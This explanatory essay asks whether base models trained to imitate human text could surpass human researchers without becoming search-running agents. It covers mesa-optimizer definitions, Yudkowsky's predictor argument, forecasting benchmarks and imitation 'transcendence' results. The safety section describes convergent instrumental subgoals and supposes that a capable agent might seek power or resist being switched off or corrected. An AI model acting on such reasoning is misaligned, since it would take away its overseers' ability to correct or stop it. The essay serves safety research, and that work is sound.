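# Can imitation learning exceed human research ability without producing an optimizer?

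## What do imitation, prediction and optimizer mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and produces a likely continuation. In the first stage of training it learns to do this from human writing alone, and the network at the end of that stage is called a base model. Suppose a user gives a base model the title page of a physics paper and asks for the rest. The page announces the solution to an open problem, and the author it names is an invented physicist who has won every prize in the field. The model may produce a fluent paper with no real solution. If it is good enough at prediction, it might instead produce the paper that such a scientist would have written, with a correct solution that no person has found. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested a similar method for exceeding human ability.

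People who work on AI safety disagree about what would have to happen inside the network for that solution to be correct. Some think the network would only be imitating, so it could do superhuman research without having goals. Others think it couldn't predict the text of a correct solution without finding the solution, that finding it requires search, and that search would give the network the drives of an agent. The disagreement is hard to follow without clear definitions of a few words, especially "optimizer".

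### How a base model produces text

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", to which their example model adds "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Training compares these numbers with the word that the document really contains. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token:

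$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The loss is about 0.8 if the document continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to slightly reduce the loss on such text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the number of examples in this stage at billions or trillions. According to course notes from Calvin University, nobody has to label them because the text already contains the right answer, which is the next word. Truth and usefulness affect the loss only insofar as they affect which word comes next.

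A forward pass is one run through the network's fixed stack of layers, and it produces the probabilities for one token. Predicting "all" after "So long and thanks for" takes one pass, and predicting the word after "all" takes another. The network therefore has the same number of layers to work with whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard sum. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) contrasts this with the way people write, since someone may have spent days on a paragraph that the network has to predict with one pass per token.

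To write new text, a program picks one token from the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. How it picks makes a large difference. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* start from "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most probable token leads to "the capital of France", while drawing at random from the full distribution can lead to "accordion Tuesday gravel". Temperature is the setting that moves between these extremes. If the network gives token $w$ the raw score $s(w)$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

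$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

In the "So long and thanks for" example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cuts the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Raising the temperature to 2 instead makes the four words' probabilities more even, ranging from 0.15 to 0.35.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out and then reads back as input before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube". A model with a chain of thought checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Writing more text gives a model more serial computation, because each new token gets its own forward pass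 and can build on the tokens before it. In the riddle example, the model also proposes, tests and chooses between candidates in text that anyone can read.

### Imitation learning and outcome-based training

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes two policies, a demonstrator's and an imitator's. A policy is a rule for picking actions given what has happened so far. The imitator succeeds if events unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator acting throughout. For a base model, the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text, and an action is a token.

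Yudkowsky prefers "predictor" to "imitator", because an actress who correctly guesses a person's mistakes and plays them need not be prone to those mistakes herself. The pseudonymous writer janus prefers "simulator", which a commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes as a name for any model that has learned by prediction and can then generate sequences by sampling from its own predictions. Both words help distinguish the network, which does the predicting, from the simulated author, the writer whose text it continues. If that author is a scientist, the network does not necessarily share the scientist's ambitions.

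In outcome-based training, a model might attempt a mathematics problem many times. A checker compares its final answers with the right one, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the successes. This is reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one variety for tasks with checkable answers and another that rewards outputs people prefer. If a model writes a correct proof in a style that no human would use, outcome-based training makes that proof more likely, while imitation makes it less likely.

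Current frontier systems are trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, write that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive "base policy". What a model trained only on human text can do still seems to matter in practice, although one reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay concluded in 2024 that the question had become academic. If the rewards introduce dangerous aims, developers have a reason to see how far they can get without them, but leaving them out will not help if good prediction already produces such aims.

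### Internal search, external search, agents and training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of an optimizer in this debate. A system is an optimizer if it runs an internal search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, not on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Similarly, good plans from a network don't prove that it searched for them, since it may have stored enough patterns to produce them without searching.

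External search happens in software around the predictor. A program might draw a thousand candidate proofs from a base model and keep the one that a proof checker accepts, so the system as a whole searches even if the network does not. In a written debate in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an artificial mathematician of this kind. Yudkowsky thought that a network like GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) would need an outer framework to direct the search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He allowed that this might be a much easier way to get superhuman theorem-proving without agency. He also said that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as one can with AlphaZero's successor MuZero. That remark is now somewhat dated, because long chains of thought let users get better answers by using more computation.

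An agent with its own aims is a stronger notion than either kind of search. Such an agent chooses its outputs for their effects on the world across many situations. The industry uses "AI agent" more loosely, for a model with tools, memory and a goal, usually typed in by a user. A base model set up this way could book a flight without having any aim that lasts beyond the prompt.

The training algorithm is also an optimizer, since it searches for weights that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and call a trained network that itself searches a mesa-optimizer. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, largely warns against confusing the training process with its product. It gives the example that evolution selected human brains for reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Its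 example from AI is a study by the company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The researchers found that the network represents features of the task as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates these curves to compare quantities. The loss does not specify this method, and knowing the loss is also not enough to tell whether a network searches internally.

Search also doesn't settle whether a system has aims. A conventional chess program tries a move, works through the replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. This makes it an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But it considers only chess moves and scores only chess positions. Its calculations don't include its power supply, so it won't resist being unplugged, however deeply it searches. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to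 expect coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

The chess program is not fully reassuring, for two reasons. First, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* observes that a network trained only to predict the next move in recorded games still gains from thinking ahead, so training can reward something like a player's foresight even when the loss doesn't measure winning. Second, research is harder to confine than chess. In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky pointed out that designing an experiment already means looking for set-ups with particular causal consequences, and those consequences are in the real world.

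### What would count as exceeding human research ability

"Exceed human research ability" could mean four things. A system could know more than any one person, and so connect a result in materials science with a method from epidemiology that no materials scientist has seen. It could do the work of the best researcher in a field with fewer mistakes. It could do more work per day, even if the work were only as good as a competent doctoral student's, because it writes fast and runs in many copies. Or it could form a concept new to everyone, as entropy once was.

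In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu and habryka discuss whether a network trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched human output. habryka expected many "vastly superhuman capabilities", and gave memorised facts, next-token prediction and the speed of writing code as examples. A system could have all three without ever having an original idea. Breadth, accuracy and speed can come from recombining or repeating kinds of work that people already do, whereas a new concept is by definition missing from the training text. The need to produce new concepts is the strongest argument for the claim that prediction must turn into search, and also for doubting that imitation could get that far at all.

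### Why the answer matters for safety

Convergent instrumental subgoals are intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal. A system meant to prove a theorem, cure a disease or make paperclips will do better with more computing power and money, and worse if somebody switches it off halfway. An agent can therefore pursue power or survival without valuing them for their own sake. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes more from the world than from the machinery, because certain actions do lead to more paperclips and any sufficiently strong search for paperclips will find those actions. These subgoals are one reason to expect that a capable agent might resist correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

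If imitation alone can produce superhuman research, developers could get new medicines, and perhaps solutions to the safety problem itself, from a system with no incentive to stay switched on. Otherwise, a laboratory that keeps improving a predictor may unintentionally produce an agent that has this incentive.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and they reply to six published arguments that they might. Ngo held in 2021 that AI systems could come to understand the world much better than people do while remaining far less agentic. Yudkowsky holds that training to predict text keeps pushing a network to improve beyond human ability, and that a network that solved the task would be unlikely to think as humans do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research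 Institute argues that predicting a good researcher requires goal-directed search. Yudkowsky also doubted in 2021, while allowing that he could be wrong, that larger GPT-like networks would reach superintelligence before systems of some other design.

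## Does learning to predict human text stop paying off at human ability?

Predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it took, so a network can keep lowering its loss after it has matched every author in the data. Yudkowsky argued this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replying to the common assumption that a network able to reproduce human text perfectly would be only as capable as the humans who wrote it and would gain nothing from further ability. His main critic accepts the point. It is less clear how much of this extra ability real networks acquire, because superhuman forecasts reduce the loss very little compared with ordinary knowledge of language.

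### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

In Yudkowsky's first example, a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the page only had to multiply. The product comes first, so the network has to factor it to predict the first factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for large primes. His second example is a page that lists hashes, each followed by the password it was made from. A hash function turns a password into a string of characters from which nobody can feasibly recover it, so predicting the passwords is practically impossible even though the page was easy to make.

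These two examples prove that predicting a text can take more ability than its author has. They don't prove that a network will learn to factor large numbers, and Yudkowsky says that GPT won't. They also have little to do with science, since learning to reverse hashes wouldn't teach a network any biology.

The results sections of scientific papers matter more here, because the scientists didn't have to predict their results. They ran the experiment and wrote down what happened. A network that has read only the introduction and methods has to predict the outcome, and to do this reliably it would need to understand the subject better than the people who had to run the experiment to find out. Yudkowsky quotes Sutskever's remark that text is a shadow of the processes that caused it, and in a results section the process is often a cell or a chemical reaction, not a person. *The Limits of Next-Token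 Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from mid-2026, gives a similar example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease that they don't understand. In one, a farmer who keeps bats comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A weak model may guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". None of the doctors had a theory of the disease, but a model would eventually need something like one to keep improving on thousands of such histories.

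This example shows that text can contain more information about the world than its writers understood. A network can learn that information only if the text contains a pattern and enough cases to reveal it. A single report of a surprising result may teach a network that result and nothing else.

Predicting human errors, the case Yudkowsky illustrates by comparison with an actress, is different. To predict which slip a person will make in a calculation, a network may also need to know the right answer. But training here rewards insight into people, and it still rewards outputting the wrong answer.

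Yudkowsky points out that the network uses one forward pass per token to predict text that may have taken days to write. This supports both sides. A network that equalled a careful author under those conditions would already be superhumanly fast. But if a proof took its author a week, a few hundred layers of computation may not be enough to predict its next step, however strongly training rewards doing so.

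### How much the loss rewards a better forecast

Averaged over the whole text, the loss is the cross-entropy between the text and the network's predictions. Let $p$ be the true probability of each possible next token, given everything before it, and let $q$ be the probability that the network assigns. With logarithms to base 2, so that the loss comes out in bits,

$$-\sum p\log_2 q \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum p\log_2 p}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum p\log_2\frac{p}{q}}_{\text{divergence of model from data}}$$

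The entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor, so training can't reduce it. The divergence is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. In the list of primes, the product determines the factors, so those tokens have zero entropy and the whole loss is divergence. A report of a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, which is the whole loss once the model gives each side probability 1/2, and greater ability doesn't reduce it.

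Human ability doesn't appear in the formula. A person who assigned probabilities to the next token would also have a divergence, and unless it were zero, the minimum loss would be lower than that person's, so a network could surpass them.

An invented example shows the size of the reward. Suppose that some tokens in the training text report a yes-or-no result, such as whether a drug lowered blood pressure. A network gives its favoured answer a probability of 60% each time and is right 60% of the time, so its forecasts are calibrated. Its average loss on these tokens is

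$$-0.6\log_2 0.6-0.4\log_2 0.4\approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

With calibrated forecasts at 80%, the loss is about 0.72 bits, which is about 0.25 bits lower. That is a large improvement for anyone deciding which drug to test, but if one token in 10,000 depends on such a forecast, the average loss falls by only 0.000025 bits per token.

Ordinary improvements in prediction are much bigger than the saving in the example. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for two open models, with 1.3 billion and 6 billion weights. On the models' own training text, the larger model's loss is about 0.43 bits per token lower, some 17,000 times the saving in the example. A network with limited capacity will mostly learn the things that reduce its loss more. But a trillion tokens of text would still contain 100 million of these rare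 yes-or-no results, and each would push the weights slightly towards better forecasts.

### Objections to Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky ended his essay with the stronger claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human" and that this is a mathematical truth. The most detailed criticism under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is that this compares a task with a level of skill. Predicting text is a task with no top score that anyone will reach, whereas being human means performing at a certain level on many tasks. Those human tasks have no natural ceiling either. According to the theory of predictive coding, which *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Doing this perfectly would take unlimited intelligence too. The critic thought the comparison makes sense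 only if the task comes with a standard of performance, such as predicting text as well as GPT-4 does.

Another commenter on the essay made the point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by choosing moves at random, without having learned anything.

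The more important objection for research is that an incentive to acquire an ability doesn't guarantee that a network will acquire it. Some people try hard to predict lottery numbers, but the prize is no evidence that they can. Every real network has limited computation, and the first critic argued that repeating the steps that led a person to make systematic errors will often be the way to predict those errors with the least computation. In that case the predictor would be imitating after all, at least for that part of the text.

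Yudkowsky replied that he was answering only the argument that networks trained on human text can't become smarter than the text because they would have no use for the extra ability. He agreed that the claim his critic attacked, about the two tasks in the abstract, was false, but said he hadn't meant to make it. In a later discussion, a defender took the disputed sentence to mean only that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human performance, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. The critic still thought the step in the essay was invalid as written, but didn't dispute the broader conclusion. Both sides therefore accept that the incentive continues past human ability, but they disagree about how much to infer from it.

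*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that more scale brings a network closer to the distribution of text on the web, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. On this view, the network becomes more truthful at first as its predictions improve, but later gains come from modelling people's falsehoods in finer detail. This seems right for opinions and arguments, where a person chose every word. It is less convincing for results sections, where predicting the text accurately usually means predicting the experiment accurately. The essay's second argument does apply to results. Recorded data often fit many different explanations, and a network reading a fixed collection of text cannot run experiments to rule some of them out, as scientists do. In the example of the new disease, the network might learn to predict the fever very well without learning whether the bats were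 involved.

### People against models at guessing the next token

Language models surpassed humans at predicting ordinary web text years ago. Shlegeris and colleagues built a website on which 60 people guessed the next token of a web page, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. The base model GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, a very small base model, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

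Part of the gap arises because people aren't used to text cut into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. Their second experiment estimated human perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 12 means the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the 54 participants saw only two candidates, the true next token and one proposed by a small GPT-2 model with 117 million weights, and stated how confident they were in each. The estimated human perplexity was worse than even that small model's. The comparison is rough, because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities and the website offered only 11 levels of confidence.

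Models kept getting better at prediction well after they matched people at it. On text that the models hadn't trained on, perplexity fell from about 29 for GPT-Neo-125M to 18 for the version with 1.3 billion weights and 12 for GPT-J with 6 billion, though with wide margins of error. Matching people at prediction didn't show research ability, since people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly suggests that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

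### Forecasting the results of research

The best evidence on how well base models predict scientific results comes from BrainBench, a 2024 neuroscience test. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from a journal's 2023 issues and had experts write a second version of each, which kept the background and methods but changed the result, for instance from "increases" to "decreases". The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, so base models could be tested without having to answer a question. Guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts and 66.2% when counting only answers from those who claimed the most expertise on an item.

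Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items, and it still beat the experts. The study's scores are close to the invented 60% and 80% above, and models with only 7 billion weights did this well. Experimental results make up only a small share of the loss, but that was evidently enough for networks to learn something that experts hadn't.

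It isn't clear what the models learned. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed scientific text also excelled at BrainBench. In reversed text, each conclusion comes before the method that led to it, so a high score may reflect statistical patterns across an abstract more than reasoning from a set-up to its outcome. Choosing between two finished results is also easier than proposing one.

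Later studies have mostly tested models that went through further training. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took GPT-4.1, a finished commercial model, and trained it further on 6,000 older pairs of ideas with known winners. With a tool that retrieved earlier papers, it chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the extra training, it scored about 52% with the same tool. An answer counted only if the model gave it regardless of which idea came first.

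On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4% (29 correct) and a majority vote of five experts scored 48.9% (22 correct), a difference of only seven pairs. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact would have given 27 correct. The system also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, which it can't have read about.

The extra training was still a form of prediction, with no reward for what an answer achieved. Outcomes of comparisons are rare tokens in ordinary text, but every example in this training ended in one. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the incentive to forecast results is real but heavily diluted. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result in the same field, with small models matching or beating frontier models after this kind of training.

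A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether a network would forecast an outcome directly, from patterns that no person has put into words, or by writing out the steps a human would take. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 both ways. It scored 77% when trained on outcomes alone and 48% when trained on its own written reasoning followed by the outcome. They suspect the second score was low because the reasoning was poor, since the model was near chance when it wrote it. Even so, the useful knowledge in this case seems not to have come from copying human reasoning.

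In the natural sciences the results are much weaker. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some were multiple-choice, but most required a number or a written explanation. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26% without web access, and human experts scored about 20%. The best models did slightly better than the experts, but their answers were too inaccurate to plan a laboratory's work around. None of the models tested was a base model, and stronger models have come out since.

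The experts were far better at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought only an experiment could settle to about 80% on those they thought predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% at every level of stated confidence. In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when the gap in perplexity was larger. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models for their confidence, while BrainBench calculated it from the models' probabilities, so the underlying networks may contain better estimates than the models' answers show. Later training could also have damaged those estimates. Sehwag and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because they didn't test base models in this way.

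Scores also depend heavily on the format of the question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested three models on 500 questions, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude Sonnet, which are not base models. Without web search, the models answered 47% to 57% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, which is close to guessing. On multiple-choice questions they scored 57% to 85%. Their yes-or-no answers were no better for papers published before their training data ended than for later ones, so possible exposure to the results during training apparently didn't help them answer.

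Forecasting whole papers is even harder. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) built forecasting tasks from 98,000 recent AI papers and tested methods ranging from simple rules to frontier language models. They then combined such methods to simulate a year of research. The simulated papers were less varied and less novel than those people wrote in the same period. A perfect predictor would have matched the real papers in both respects, because the divergence between its distribution and the human one is zero only when it produces unusual papers as often as people do.

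## How can a model trained by imitation beat everyone it learned from?

A model trained by imitation can sometimes beat every person it learned from, because people make different mistakes and know different things, and the model learns from all of them. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual view, that the quality of the demonstrations sets a "ceiling" on the imitator's performance. The reasoning is that a perfect predictor of human text would make human mistakes as often as people make them. This ceiling has been proved for one way of sampling from a model.

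### Why a perfect imitator only matches the average expert at temperature 1

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word in their title for cases where a model trained on several experts' outputs scores higher than the best of those experts. Each of $k$ experts responds to an input $x$, such as a chess position, by choosing an output $y$, such as a move, with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good the output is, and $R(f)$ is the average reward that $f$ earns over the test inputs. The model never sees the rewards. If $\hat f$ is the trained model, transcendence means that

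$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues assume that all the experts cover the same inputs equally, so that each training example comes from an expert picked at random. They also give the model unlimited data and the capacity to learn any function, so its probabilities match the data, which are an equal mixture of the experts:

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

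At temperature 1, the model gives each output exactly as often as this mixture does. Its expected reward is therefore the same as if someone picked an expert at random for every question and used that expert's answer:

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't be higher than its largest value, so the model can't beat the best expert, and it does worse than that expert unless all the experts are equally good. More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, because the model in this proof already imitates the experts perfectly.

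### Low temperature works as a vote

Lowering the temperature can let the model beat its best expert because it favours outputs that many experts agree on. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares each probability before rescaling, and near temperature 0 the most probable output takes almost all the probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, always giving the most probable answer would beat that expert.

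Suppose that every chess position has ten legal moves, of which one is right. Three specialists each know the right move in a different third of the positions and guess among the ten moves everywhere else. Each of them scores

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{10}=0.4$$

In any position, the imitator has learned from one specialist who knows the right move and two who guess. It gives the right move a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4, and each of the nine wrong moves about 0.07. At temperature 1 it scores 0.4, as the theorem requires. Near temperature 0 it always plays the right move and scores 1.0, although no specialist knows the right move in more than a third of positions.

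Now suppose the two non-specialists always play the same wrong move as each other instead of guessing. That move has a probability of 2/3 and the right one 1/3, so the vote picks the wrong move in every position.

| | Non-specialists guess | Non-specialists share a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Each specialist alone | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Imitator, temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Imitator, temperature 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
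| Imitator, temperature near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose each non-specialist plays the popular wrong move with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses. The guesses add equally to every move, so the right move wins the vote if the specialist's contribution of 1 exceeds the other two's combined $2q$, which means $q$ must be below one half. If only one of $k$ experts knows the answer, the condition becomes $(k-1)q<1$. With 100 experts, the one who is right is outvoted if the others each have a tendency of just over 1% towards the same mistake.

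The vote can also work with a single expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling beats an expert who picks at random with some fixed probability and otherwise gives the best answer. Psychologists found a similar effect long before language models existed. A simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgments often does better than the expert because it leaves out the expert's inconsistency.

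### Chess networks that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained networks with 50 million weights, called ChessFormers, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and another from those up to 1500. The records included the result of each game but no board, rules or scores for the quality of moves. Zhang and colleagues rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

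At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although a more detailed analysis puts the first at about 1450. They exceeded those limits only at low temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed its limit at all.

The improvement came mostly from avoiding blunders. Zhang and colleagues took games that the 1000 network played at the lowest temperature and compared each move with 100 moves sampled from the same network at temperature 1. On average, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, with much larger gains in a few positions. The network still chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

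Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 network failed because its teachers' moves were too alike. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. The variety of moves fell as the cap rose, at least in the common positions where they could measure it. With only three networks, though, this explanation is hard to test. Both successful networks ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as a network of this size can play without seeing the board.

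An earlier set of chess networks gives some reason to prefer the second explanation. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes networks that imitate players at particular levels, including 1100, 1500 and 1900. According to Lichess, each version plays above the level of the games it learned from, like a committee whose members' mistakes average out. If this is true of the 1900 version, voting still helps above 1500.

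Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. This evidence is weaker because they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

### When specialists write about what they know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. In "skill denoising", the model gives the answer that a vote among its sources would produce. In "skill selection", it answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In "skill generalization", it combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could.

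To test these, Abreu and colleagues needed facts that no model could have seen before. They took the structure of a collection of facts from Wikidata and used the model GPT-4o-mini to replace the real names with invented ones. This gave them a knowledge graph, in which some 54,500 facts, such as where a person died, link about 25,000 people, places and other entities. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about these entities.

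In the denoising test, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 of the experts know the answer to any given question and the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common one even though most experts get it wrong. At temperature 1, models in this test did about as well as a single expert.

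The vote fails when non-experts share a misconception, as real ones often do. Skill selection can still work if specialists write most of the text about their own subjects. In the chess example with the shared wrong move, suppose each specialist supplied more than half of the training games for the positions they understood. The right move would again be the most probable, and the imitator would beat all three specialists even at temperature 1. The theorem about averages doesn't apply here because it assumes that the experts cover the same inputs equally.

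For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_a(x)$ be the reward that $a$ can expect on question $x$, and let $g(a\mid x)$ be the share of the text about $x$ that $a$ wrote. Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both experts at temperature 1 only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

So each expert must tend to write more on questions where they are the better of the two. If they write equally about everything, the second bracket is always zero, which gives the earlier theorem again. The condition isn't sufficient, because if $a$ is better on every question, adding any of $b$'s text makes the model worse than $a$ alone.

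To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave each expert knowledge of 1% or 10% of the graph, concentrated in certain areas. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect with enough experts, and improved as the experts kept more closely to what they knew. However, the experts' false beliefs appear to have been independent, so the experiment doesn't show how well selection works when most experts share a misconception.

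Some sciences probably meet the condition better than others. Few people outside particle physics write about its details, whereas much of the text about diets comes from people with no training in nutrition.

### Combining facts that no single author knew

With selection, the model can only give answers that somebody already had. But research often depends on combining facts from different fields. For example, a geneticist might know which protein a gene produces and a pharmacologist might know which drug blocks that protein, while neither knows that the drug could counteract the gene.

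Abreu and colleagues tested this with two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. Each simulated expert knew one subject area and had no false beliefs. A one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model learned the single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts where both steps belonged to the same expert. The test questions joined facts from different experts, and the model had to answer without first writing down the intermediate name.

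The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that didn't combine facts. Training on more varied phrasings of the single facts raised its score to 37%. When the model could write the intermediate name first, it scored over 60%. Writing the name splits one question that no expert could answer into two that some expert could, so the task becomes skill selection again.

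Abreu and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why a network would learn to combine facts. It could memorise every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts and apply the same lookup twice. If training favours simpler solutions, the network will learn the double lookup once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus some fixed complexity for chaining them. Their experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, but the model got two thirds of the questions wrong. Either the fixed complexity is large or real networks are worse at chaining than Abreu and colleagues assume.

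Studies of networks' internals support the second possibility. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that a model often retrieves the right intermediate entity but doesn't use it in later layers. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) links the ability to combine facts to what the model was exposed to in pretraining. We therefore can't rely on a base model to connect two facts just because both were in its training data, though it is more likely to do so if it writes out its reasoning.

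The test was also easier than research because each question named the two links to follow. A scientist looking for a new treatment has to decide which of a vast number of known facts to combine. Imitation may help with that choice too, if the model has learned what kinds of connection researchers find promising, but these experiments didn't test whether it does.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

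A vote can help more when the voters' mistakes are less alike. This similarity is hard to measure for human authors, but several groups have measured it for language models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a strong model produced 12 candidate answers to each problem, and a panel of separately trained models chose among them. On one benchmark, the panel's choice was right 56.7% of the time. The first model's most frequent answer was right only 36.7% of the time, since a model tends to repeat the same mistake. The paper attributes the panel's advantage to differences between its members' errors.

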